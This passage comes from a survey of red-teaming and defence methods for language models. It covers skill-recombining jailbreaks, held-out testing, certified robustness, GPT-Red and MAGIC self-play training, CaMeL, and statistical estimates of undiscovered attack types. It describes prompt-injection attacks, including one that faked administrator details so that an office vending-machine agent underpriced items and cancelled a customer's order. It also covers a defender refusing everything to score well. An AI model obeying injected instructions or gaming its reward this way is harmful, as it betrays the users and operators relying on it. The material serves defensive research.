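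The wording of the request made a large difference, however. Asked for "a small mutation", the model produced an average of 52 different programs with only 1.7 skeletons between them. Asked for "exploratory modifications", it produced 269 programs with 140 skeletons, about as many as the random method. Some models also varied their programs much more than others, and the two models tested both with and without reasoning explored more with it. The experiment used a tiny programming language and didn't reward good programs, so the numbers won't apply to attack code, but they make it plausible that an agent's lack of invention comes partly from its instructions. Counting skeletons would also be a useful addition to embedding distance for anyone who searches over programs, because many different programs can share a skeleton.

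*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) studies searches for equations and programs. It found that having a model repeatedly improve a parent program worked no better than asking for programs from scratch each time, but that recombining parts from an outside collection helped on hard problems. This fits the seed-library result and suggests that an agent gains more from a varied library than from extra rounds of editing.

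The main evidence that generated attacks can be new comes from RedDarwin, where ten programs invented without an assigned parent succeeded 83.2% of the time on average during development. Several of them changed the target's task instead of adding another disguise to the request. But the agent could see the whole library while it wrote them, so they may still have drawn on earlier attacks. The inventions also held up less well on unseen models than the programs that combined existing attacks.

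Present evidence suggests that agents mostly recombine known methods, and the few apparent inventions usually resemble published work. This matters more for studying machine creativity than for testing a defence. Version 82 of the *Claudini* program consists almost entirely of published parts, yet it broke Meta-SecAlign-70B more reliably than any of the older attacks. A defence that has withstood each known attack separately may still fail against two of them combined.

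## Building and testing defences for unlisted attacks

If most new attacks recombine old ones, a defence built from known attacks may also stop some that nobody has listed. Developers can measure how far this protection extends by leaving some known attacks out of development and testing the defence on them at the end. They can try to extend it by training the defence on new combinations of old attacks, or against an attack generator that keeps improving. A few defences come with guarantees that depend on a threat model rather than a list of attacks.

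### Testing on held-out attack families

In a held-out family test, developers train the defence on some attack families and test it on others. Suppose they have ten families and train on eight. Before training, attacks from all ten succeed 60% of the time. Afterwards, fresh attacks from the eight training families succeed 5% of the time, and attacks from the other two succeed 45% of the time. Training has cut the success rate by 55 percentage points for the training families and by 15 for the held-out ones, and only the second figure is evidence about unlisted attacks. That figure depends on which two families the developers held out, so they should repeat the test with other pairs and report the worst result as well as the average.

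The split between training and held-out attacks has to be by mechanism, not by name. GCG has so many names that a random split by name would almost certainly put it on both sides. Hybrid attacks cause a similar leak, so if role play is in the training set and translation is held out, an attack that uses both should stay out of training.

Splitting attacks by date comes closer to what a deployed system faces, because the defence is developed using only attacks published before a cut-off. But later attacks may be close copies of earlier ones, and a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. The strictest version tests only on attack families whose first known example appeared after both the cut-off and the end of the model's training data, which usually leaves few attacks to test with.

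### From one threat model to a larger one

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) formulates the problem mathematically for image classifiers. A defender trains on a source threat model *S* and then faces a larger target threat model *T*, which permits everything in *S* and more. The risk under a threat model is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst permitted version of each image. The defender can measure the risk under *S* and wants to know how much higher it could be under *T*.

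The answer depends on how much the network's internal features can move. Split the network into a feature extractor *h* and a final stage that turns features into a label. The variation of *h* is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The worst image under *S* and the worst under *T* both belong to *T*, so on average their features are no further apart than *V*(*h*,*T*). If the final stage magnifies a distance by at most σ, and the loss function by at most ρ, then

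$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Suppose the variation is 0.5, σ is 1 and ρ is 1.41, the value for the usual classification loss. The loss under *T* can then exceed the loss under *S* by at most 0.71. If the network's average worst-case loss was 0.40 in training, it will be at most 1.11 under the unforeseen attack.

The defender can't compute *V*(*h*,*T*) without knowing *T*. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an "expansion function" exists, which caps the variation under *T* given the variation under *S*. Reducing the variation under *S* then also lowers the cap. They prove that such a function exists for linear feature extractors when the threat models are limits on pixel changes. No such function exists in general if *S* contains only the unaltered image, because the variation under *S* is then zero whatever the network does. For ordinary neural networks, they have only measurements.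 Across 315 saved versions of a network, the variation under the larger threat model stayed below a line with a fairly small slope, but both threat models were limits on pixel changes.

A defence based on the theory adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. For each training image, the program searches for the two permitted versions whose features differ most, then adds the distance between those features, times a chosen weight, to the loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks trained with and without the penalty. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of the training attack, larger pixel changes, small spatial distortions and colour shifts.

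| Network, images and limit in training | Penalty | Unattacked images | Training attack | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, total change | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
| | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, change per pixel | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, change per pixel | No | 85.9 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| | Yes | 72.7 | 49.9 | 14.7 |
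| ResNet-18, ImageNette, change per pixel | No | 80.6 | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| | Yes | 78.0 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

The WideResNet scored the same against the training attack with and without the penalty, so a tester who used only that attack would have missed the benefit. With the penalty, this network gained 14 points under attack but lost 13 on unattacked images. Most of the gain was against spatial distortions. The penalty did not help the ResNet-18 in the second pair of rows against larger total changes (24.9% without it, 24.4% with it).

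Training with a broader threat model can improve accuracy against attacks as much as adding the penalty. Dai and colleagues also used a training method that limits how different two images look, as measured by a neural network. With a tight limit, the penalty raised accuracy against four attacks together from 2.1% to 24.9%. Doubling the limit without the penalty gave 27.8%, but accuracy on unattacked images was 71.6%, compared with 85.1% for the tight limit with the penalty.

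The weight of the penalty differs between these networks. Anyone who copies the method should tune the weight on a separate set of attacks, because the target attacks would no longer be unforeseen if they were used for tuning. The bound can be very loose, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, so it is more useful for guiding training than for predicting how much damage a new attack will do.

### Scoring many attacks at once

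Four attacks is a small sample. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. None of the classifiers had trained on more than a small share of these attacks.

The benchmark divides a classifier's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on exactly that attack, and multiplies by 100. This "competitiveness ratio" is similar to the scale Kang and colleagues used. Raw accuracy would be misleading because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. A classifier with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the specialist has 50%, and one with 2% accuracy scores 3.3 if the specialist has 60%.

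The classifier with the best average score over the 180 attacks, 67.76, had trained on three kinds of pixel change with extra data. The best worst-case score was only 3.30, from a different classifier that used the variation penalty together with the limit on visible difference. Every classifier did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. Spatial distortions were the hardest type overall.

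The average score can also rise while the worst-case score falls or stays the same, so a developer who follows only the average can approve changes that don't help in the worst case. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because accuracy fell under one type of distortion. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but left the worst-case score about the same.

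A second measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops in accuracy. It compares attacks used in training with attacks of nearly equal difficulty, and takes the largest change in accuracy per unit of difficulty. The idea is good, but a tiny error in measuring difficulty can greatly change the result. For example, if two attacks differ by 0.01 points in difficulty and 20 points in accuracy, the constant is 2,000. The two scores are easier to interpret than the constant.

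### Training on combinations of known skills

Training a language model on whole attacks teaches it only the combinations of skills that somebody has already published. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* introduces Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), which trains the model on many different mixtures of the basic jailbreak skills in the paper's dictionary. The paper reports substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several turns, while over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) stayed low. The range of skills covered mattered, as did the number of examples.

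We would expect this if later attacks mostly reuse old skills. No training set can contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible mixtures, so the method relies on protection carrying over to the rest. Developers who use it should run two held-out tests. One holds back certain mixtures of skills that the model has seen in other training examples, and the other removes a skill from training entirely. A defence that passes only the first test has learned to handle new mixtures of familiar skills, but not new skills.

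### GPT-Red and training by self-play

Developers can train an attacking model alongside the defence instead of preparing the mixtures in advance. OpenAI had observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent. The largest published effort of this kind is GPT-Red, an attacker that specialises in prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained it from a copy of GPT-5.5, using about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

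Each round of training has these steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually one tool result or a few unimportant files, and a goal, such as leaking a password.
3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it, as often as its query limit allows.
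4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker then gets no reward.
5. The program inserts a valid attack into the defender's task and lets the defender carry on.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Both models' weights change in the direction that earned rewards.

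The defender in step 6 gets no reward if it fails at the user's task. Without this condition, a model could get the reward by refusing to read any email, since it would then resist every injection in an inbox.

An attacker trained against a single defender tended to rely on one kind of attack. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses made the attacker examine each one before attacking. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others. The defenders also improved more when the attacker was trained alongside them than when Wallace and colleagues used a fixed attacker, even one that could query the defender.

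They then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest that were not part of its training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Some of this gap comes from access to the target. Without special training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had one try to write an attack, and did much better when it could test attacks on the target. Training against earlier OpenAI models may also have prepared GPT-Red for this target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

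Two other tests are closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent on ten new data-theft tasks. It did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones but kept making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. In the second, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real system to sell an expensive item for $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. It did this by faking the details that marked a message as coming from an administrator.

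OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. The results depend a lot on how different the test was from that training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, typed into the chat | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red attacking live in the contest scenarios | Under 4% succeed |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% succeed, against 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
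| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain held out of training | Model resists more than 50%, up to 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest, replayed | None succeed |

The fourth row is the most informative about unlisted attacks, and its results are much worse than the first row's. It covers several held-out sets. For one set, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. This test is hard, but it doesn't hold out a family of attacks, because a strong attack can use the same mechanism as a weak one. For another set, they held out a whole domain, agentic coding, which changes the task and the tools but not necessarily the attacker's tricks. Grading errors also keep some of these scores below 100%, so the model's real failure rate is somewhat lower than the row suggests.

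OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected and that it also ran tests for over-refusal, but the announcement gives no figures for either. (It also says the company began training on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red with GPT-5.3, whereas the paper says GPT-5.2. Either way, GPT-5.1 is a fair baseline.)

### Keeping the attacker varied and the defender useful

Few developers could afford a run on this scale. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) is a cheaper way to get varied attacks. Its attacker is a small language model rewarded for prompts that draw harmful answers. Left alone, it finds one productive topic, such as locating somebody's home address, and keeps rewording the same request. At regular intervals, the program trains the target to refuse everything found so far, resets the attacker to its original state and starts again. The old prompts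 no longer earn a reward, so the attacker has to find different ones. Variety stopped growing after about five rounds.

To compare two attackers, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target on each attacker's prompts, then tested each copy against the other attacker's prompts. Prompts from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on prompts from the same attacker without the resets, while the reverse rate was 0.07%. The paper's reported gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two rates, not an increase in one attacker's success. The swap is a very good test because it reveals attacks that one generator finds and the other doesn't. Retraining the target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or roughly 6%, to a run of about 22.5 hours.

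The prompts also worked as training data for other models. After training on prompts found by attacking a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.3% of the attacks in the comparison, against 70.5% after training on prompts from the method without resets. However, many of the prompts are plain harmful questions, so they vary mostly in topic, not in mechanism. Embedding distance, the usual measure of variety, was high even for some sets of prompts that covered only a few categories of harm, so Yun and colleagues measured the spread over categories directly. They also tested the retrained model on six standard tests of general ability, but these would not show whether it had started to refuse harmless requests.

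MAGIC, the system in which Wen and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, does measure this. Half of its training requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeed (%) | Harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, answered (%) | Other harmless requests, answered (%) |
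|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Undisguised requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Attacker that doesn't learn | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Attacker and defender both learn | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

On this benchmark, the model trained with a learning attacker was easier to break than the one trained with a fixed attacker, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. Testers need both ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that resemble attacks. The model in the second row answered almost all of the ordinary ones but refused half of those that resembled an attack, so it seems to have learned to recognise what a jailbreak looks like.

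### Whether the defence has learned the generator's habits

A defence trained against one generator may learn to spot that generator's phrasing, favourite disguises or way of building up an attack. The generator's success rate then falls towards zero, although other attackers can still succeed. MAGIC shows signs of this. Its attacker made less and less progress during training, and attacker and defender settled into a balance. Wen and colleagues then tested the trained defender against other attack programs, using requests from HarmBench. The middle column shows SmoothLLM, a defence that needs no training.

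| Attack | No defence (%) | SmoothLLM (%) | MAGIC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 20.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 61.3 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 62.2 | 24.4 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 70.3 | 54.7 |

MAGIC's protection clearly extends beyond its own attacker, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on more than half the requests. These attack programs also overlap partly with MAGIC's training, because its attacker's training examples included role play and persuasion, which PAIR also uses.

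A proper test needs several attackers, each differing from the training generator in its own way. If developers have trained a defence against generator A, they can first run A unchanged, then train A further against the finished defence, then use a generator B built from another company's model with a different search method, and finally let people attack the live system. Each attacker should get the same number of queries. The developers should also check that A and B are about equally strong against the undefended model, since otherwise a low success rate for B may only mean that B is weak. If A succeeds 1% of the time, the retrained A 3% and B 40%, the defence has mostly learned to stop the kinds of attack A produces.

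The published results for GPT-5.6 are missing two tests, one using a version of GPT-Red retrained against GPT-5.6 and one using an independent attacker with live access. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks during the live test, but OpenAI had finished training it before using it on GPT-5.6. The human attacks came from a different source, but people had written them in advance, so replaying them tested the model only against a fixed list.

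Some outside evidence covers jailbreaks, for which GPT-Red has had less training. The agent using the RedDarwin library succeeded against GPT-5.6-Sol on every goal. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results on prompt injection, but those results don't show general robustness.

### Guarantees for classifiers

Wen and colleagues also prove that a perfect defender in their game would always answer safely. The proof is short because refusing is always safe, so an optimal defender never has to do worse. Training doesn't reach that optimum, as the table shows, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the trained network is safe.

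Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), gives such a guarantee for image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the top label has a probability of at least *p*₁ under the noise and every other label at most *p*₂, no change shorter than *R* can alter the answer:

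$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model labels the noisy copies "panda" at least 90% of the time. Each other label then appears at most 10% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

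The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The radius limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by about 3 steps out of 255. In a 224-by-224 photograph, which has 150,528 values, the attacker can move each by less than half a step. Changing every value by the usual limit of 8/255 puts either image far outside the certified region, and so does adding moderately thick fog. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also put it far outside.

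The certificate also guarantees only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified. It has a small chance of being invalid, because the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which is far too slow for many applications. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified a correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. More noise increases the radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the picture, so the vote becomes less clear and accuracy falls.

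Text has no comparable measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewording can preserve it. SmoothLLM applies a similar idea to chatbots by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and taking a vote among the responses. In the table above, it more than halved the success rate of GCG, whose suffixes stop working when a few characters change. It hardly affected TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, and AutoDAN succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

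### Limiting what untrusted data can trigger

Defenders can get a different kind of guarantee against prompt injection, because they can restrict what the agent does instead of what the attacker writes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design of the kind that Nasr and colleagues left out of their attacks.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. In CaMeL, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a policy before each action. For example, a policy might allow a confidential report to go only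 to people who already have access.

A hidden instruction in the email therefore can't add a step to the program, however it is worded, but it can still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The policy has to catch that by blocking the message or asking the user. The guarantee therefore depends on how good the policies are. It also requires that the software has no bugs, that it labels data correctly and that the user's own request is trustworthy.

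CaMeL was moderately less useful than an undefended agent on AgentDojo, completing 77% of the tasks compared with 84%. The design suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. If a user says "do whatever the email asks", the program can't be written before somebody reads the email. Strict policies also interrupt the user with permission requests, and people who get many of them may start to approve them without reading.

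The guarantee does not cover several attacks. Injected text can make the assistant give a false summary, since this needs no forbidden action. Information can leak indirectly, for instance if the number of web requests depends on a secret. The guarantee also does not cover jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. The vending machine is a harder case, since its customers are both the users and the possible attackers. A design-level defence would have to check the sender's account in ordinary code before changing a price, so that a customer could not gain an administrator's rights through a message.

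Testers can attack such a design too, but if their generator only rewords injections, they will mostly be testing the models inside the design. The search space should include the policies, the labels and the sequence of permitted actions, because a successful attack will probably combine steps that are each allowed.

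## Estimating what remains undiscovered and wording the claim

When a search for attacks ends, the tester has to say something about the attacks it missed. Ecologists surveying rainforest insects use the number of species they saw only once or twice to estimate how many they missed, and software testers have borrowed the method. For attacks on AI systems, it gives a rough idea of what the same generator would find next, but is little help in predicting what a different attacker would find.

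### The chance that the next success is of a new type

Suppose a generator has produced 200 successful attacks on a system, and the tester has sorted them into 30 types. Twelve types appeared once, six appeared twice, and the other 12 account for the remaining 176 attacks.

The missing mass is the probability that the generator's next success belongs to a type not yet seen. The tester can estimate it from the share of attacks that are the only ones of their type. Of the 200 attacks, 12 (6%) are, and each of them would have been new if it had come last. If the attacks are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, their order makes no difference, so the 201st success also has about a 6% chance of being new.

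The same argument works in symbols. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a success belongs to type *i*. After *n* successes, type *i* is still unseen with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the missing mass *M*ₙ is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Type *i* turns up exactly once with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* successes could be the one. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, *f*₁. Dividing by *n* gives

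$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}=\mathbb{E}[M_{n-1}]$$

So *f*₁/*n* is, on average, exactly right for a sample with one fewer success. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that for the full sample it is too high by at most 1/*n* on average, which is half a percentage point here. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

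At 6%, the tester should expect to need about 17 more successes to find a new type. The other 94% is the share of this generator's successes that fall into the 30 known types, so it would be wrong to report it as the share of possible attacks that the search has found.

The estimate is also rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.61/*n*. For 200 successes, that means a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. A bound given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) holds for any mix of types, but it is much looser. With it, the tester can be 95% confident only that the estimate is within about 36 points of the missing mass, so the missing mass could be as high as 42%. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take more than 10,000 successful attacks.

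### How many types are missing

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the smallest number of missing types from *f*₁ and *f*₂, the number of types seen twice. Write *f*₀ for the number of types not seen at all. On average,

$$f_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^n,\qquad f_1=n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad f_2=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{n-2}$$

Each term in the middle sum is the square root of the product of the matching terms in the other two sums. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two, which gives

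$$f_0\;\ge\;\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In the example, 12² / (2 × 6) is 12, and the factor 199/200 hardly changes it, so at least about 12 more types probably exist, for a total of 42 or more. The two sides of the inequality are equal when all types are equally common. If some types are extremely rare, the true number could be far higher, which is why *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes the result as a lower bound.

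The inequality holds for averages, so the estimate from a single sample can exceed the true number by chance. If three of the six types seen twice had been seen a third time, *f*₂ would be 3 and the estimate would double to 24. *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity* counts types of immune cell with a version that corrects for bias, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)), which in this example gives about 9 missing types instead of 12. A cruder method in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* divides the 30 known types by 0.94 and gets 32 in total, but it assumes the missing types are as common as the known ones.

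### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds, the tester has no types to count but can still set an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which is known as the rule of three.

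The limit applies only to that generator, on the same kind of task and with the same judge. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To support a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 goals are less informative than one attempt at each of 300 goals, because if the first attempt at a goal fails, the other nine will often fail too. If all ten attempts at a goal always had the same result, the tester would have only 30 observations, and the limit would be about 10%.

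### How well the estimates work in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these estimates to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to the insect's species. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on a library that reads image files. AFL generated 973 million inputs, and none caused a crash.

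| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

The falling chance of finding a new path helped in deciding when to stop. AFL's own display showed only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become much rarer.

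The estimated totals were less reliable. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate should have been a lower bound, but it was almost 1,000 higher. The 24-hour estimate was a little low, as a lower bound should be, but taking it as the true total would have made the search seem closer to finished than it was.

Part of the difficulty is that AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and makes variations on them, so one find can lead to many others. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted that this would rise to 71.7% after five more minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

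In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts in this way. A tester who relies on them to decide when to stop might end the search orders of magnitude too early. Böhme and his colleagues developed new estimators to deal with this.

Other researchers have suggested waiting until the number of program elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice, on the theory that feedback then has little effect. In the example with 200 attacks, those numbers are 12 and 6, so the tester would have to continue. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that the supporting proof applies only when all elements are equally likely to turn up. They have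 published a plan to test the idea on real programs.

The estimate can err in the other direction when one input reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th run of a program enters a long, unexplored section. The number of elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real software, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's.

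Testers who count tactics need the same correction, because one jailbreak can combine several. If 12 tactics each turned up once, but five of them were in the same attack and the other seven were in separate attacks, only eight attacks contain a tactic seen once, and the estimate falls from 6% to 4%.

### Why the estimates are weaker for attacks

Böhme notes that the estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can produce, just as an ecologist's estimates cover only insects large enough for the net to catch. This limit matters more in security than in ecology because an attacker can look for whatever the tester's generator couldn't produce. If a generator writes only English prompts, even a missing mass of zero is no evidence about attacks in other languages.

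Most attack generators also adapt, as AFL does. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies systems that generate candidates, check them and learn from the ones they accept. It shows that the Good-Turing estimate then measures the variety within the current batch, not how much the whole search has left to find. A generator that keeps reusing two known types of attack may produce 200 successes with no type seen only once. The estimated missing mass is then zero, even if the defence has dozens of other weaknesses. In the paper's model, feedback can also permanently restrict a generator to its early finds, unless something keeps pulling it back towards its original behaviour.

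A tester can avoid some of this by freezing the generator after the search and drawing a new batch of independent attacks from it. If five of 200 new successes belong to types missing from the archive when the batch began, then an estimated 2.5% or so of the frozen generator's successful attacks are of new types. This estimate doesn't require the Good-Turing formula and is easier to explain, but it still describes only one generator.

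The results also depend heavily on how the tester divides attacks into types, which is difficult even for people who build attack taxonomies. The table shows how the example's results change when the tester sorts the same 200 attacks a little differently. It uses the bias-corrected formula because the simpler one would divide by zero in the last row.

| How the tester sorts the rare attacks | Types found | Missing mass | Estimated missing types |
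|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the 12 types seen once into six pairs | 24 | 0% | 0 |
| As in the original example | 30 | 6% | 9 |
| Splits each of the six types seen twice in two | 36 | 12% | 276 |

A tester who publishes such an estimate should have two people sort the attacks independently and report both results. A judge's false positives can also distort the count, since a harmless answer mistaken for a successful attack may look like the only example of its type. If four of the 12 types seen once were mistakes, the simpler Chao estimate would fall from 12 to about 5.

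Researchers have used estimates of this kind to evaluate language models, with mixed results. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, repeatedly asked models to name theorems and diseases, then used a more elaborate version of the Good-Turing method to estimate how many more each model could name. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, at 1,189 compared with 1,064.

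Some of their other estimates are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. For Mistral-7B, the estimated total was 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The second category includes the first, so at least one estimate must be wrong. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 have the same problem, with 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts of all kinds.

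No published work seems to apply these estimators to types of jailbreak or prompt injection, so nobody knows how accurate they would be there. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned check that groups the same fuzzing data into shorter and longer time intervals. A reliable estimate should hardly change. A tester could do the same by grouping attacks into sessions of different lengths.

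Even with an accurate estimate, a more basic problem is that an attacker needs only one type of attack that works. If a type makes up 0.1% of the generator's successes, a sample of 200 successes has an 82% chance of missing it. Once somebody finds it and posts it online, other attackers can use it every time, however rare it was in the tester's sample.

### Deciding which generator to run next

The estimates are more dependable for deciding where to spend the remaining budget, because a mistake there only wastes some effort. Bubeck and his co-authors worked on a similar problem in power grids, where engineers have several ways to generate possible failures and can simulate only some of them. For a tester with several generators, their rule would be to run the generator with the highest value of

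$$\frac{u_i}{n_i}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of attempts by generator *i*, *t* is the number of attempts by all generators, and *u*ᵢ counts the types that have turned up exactly once in the whole test, with generator *i* as the finder. A type that two generators have found doesn't count for either. The second term favours generators that have had few attempts, and the tester chooses *c* to set how strongly.

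If one generator has eight such types in 400 attempts and another has six in 100, the first terms are 2% and 6%, so the tester should run the second generator next. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the rule is close to optimal for very large problems in which the sources don't overlap and every item from a source is equally likely. Attack generators won't meet those conditions, but the rule also did well in the paper's simulations when the conditions didn't hold.

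### Wording the result

Suppose a company tests its email assistant and announces that it is "robust to prompt injection, including novel attacks". No test could support this claim, since it covers every attacker and every future attack. A supportable version might read as follows (the figures are invented):

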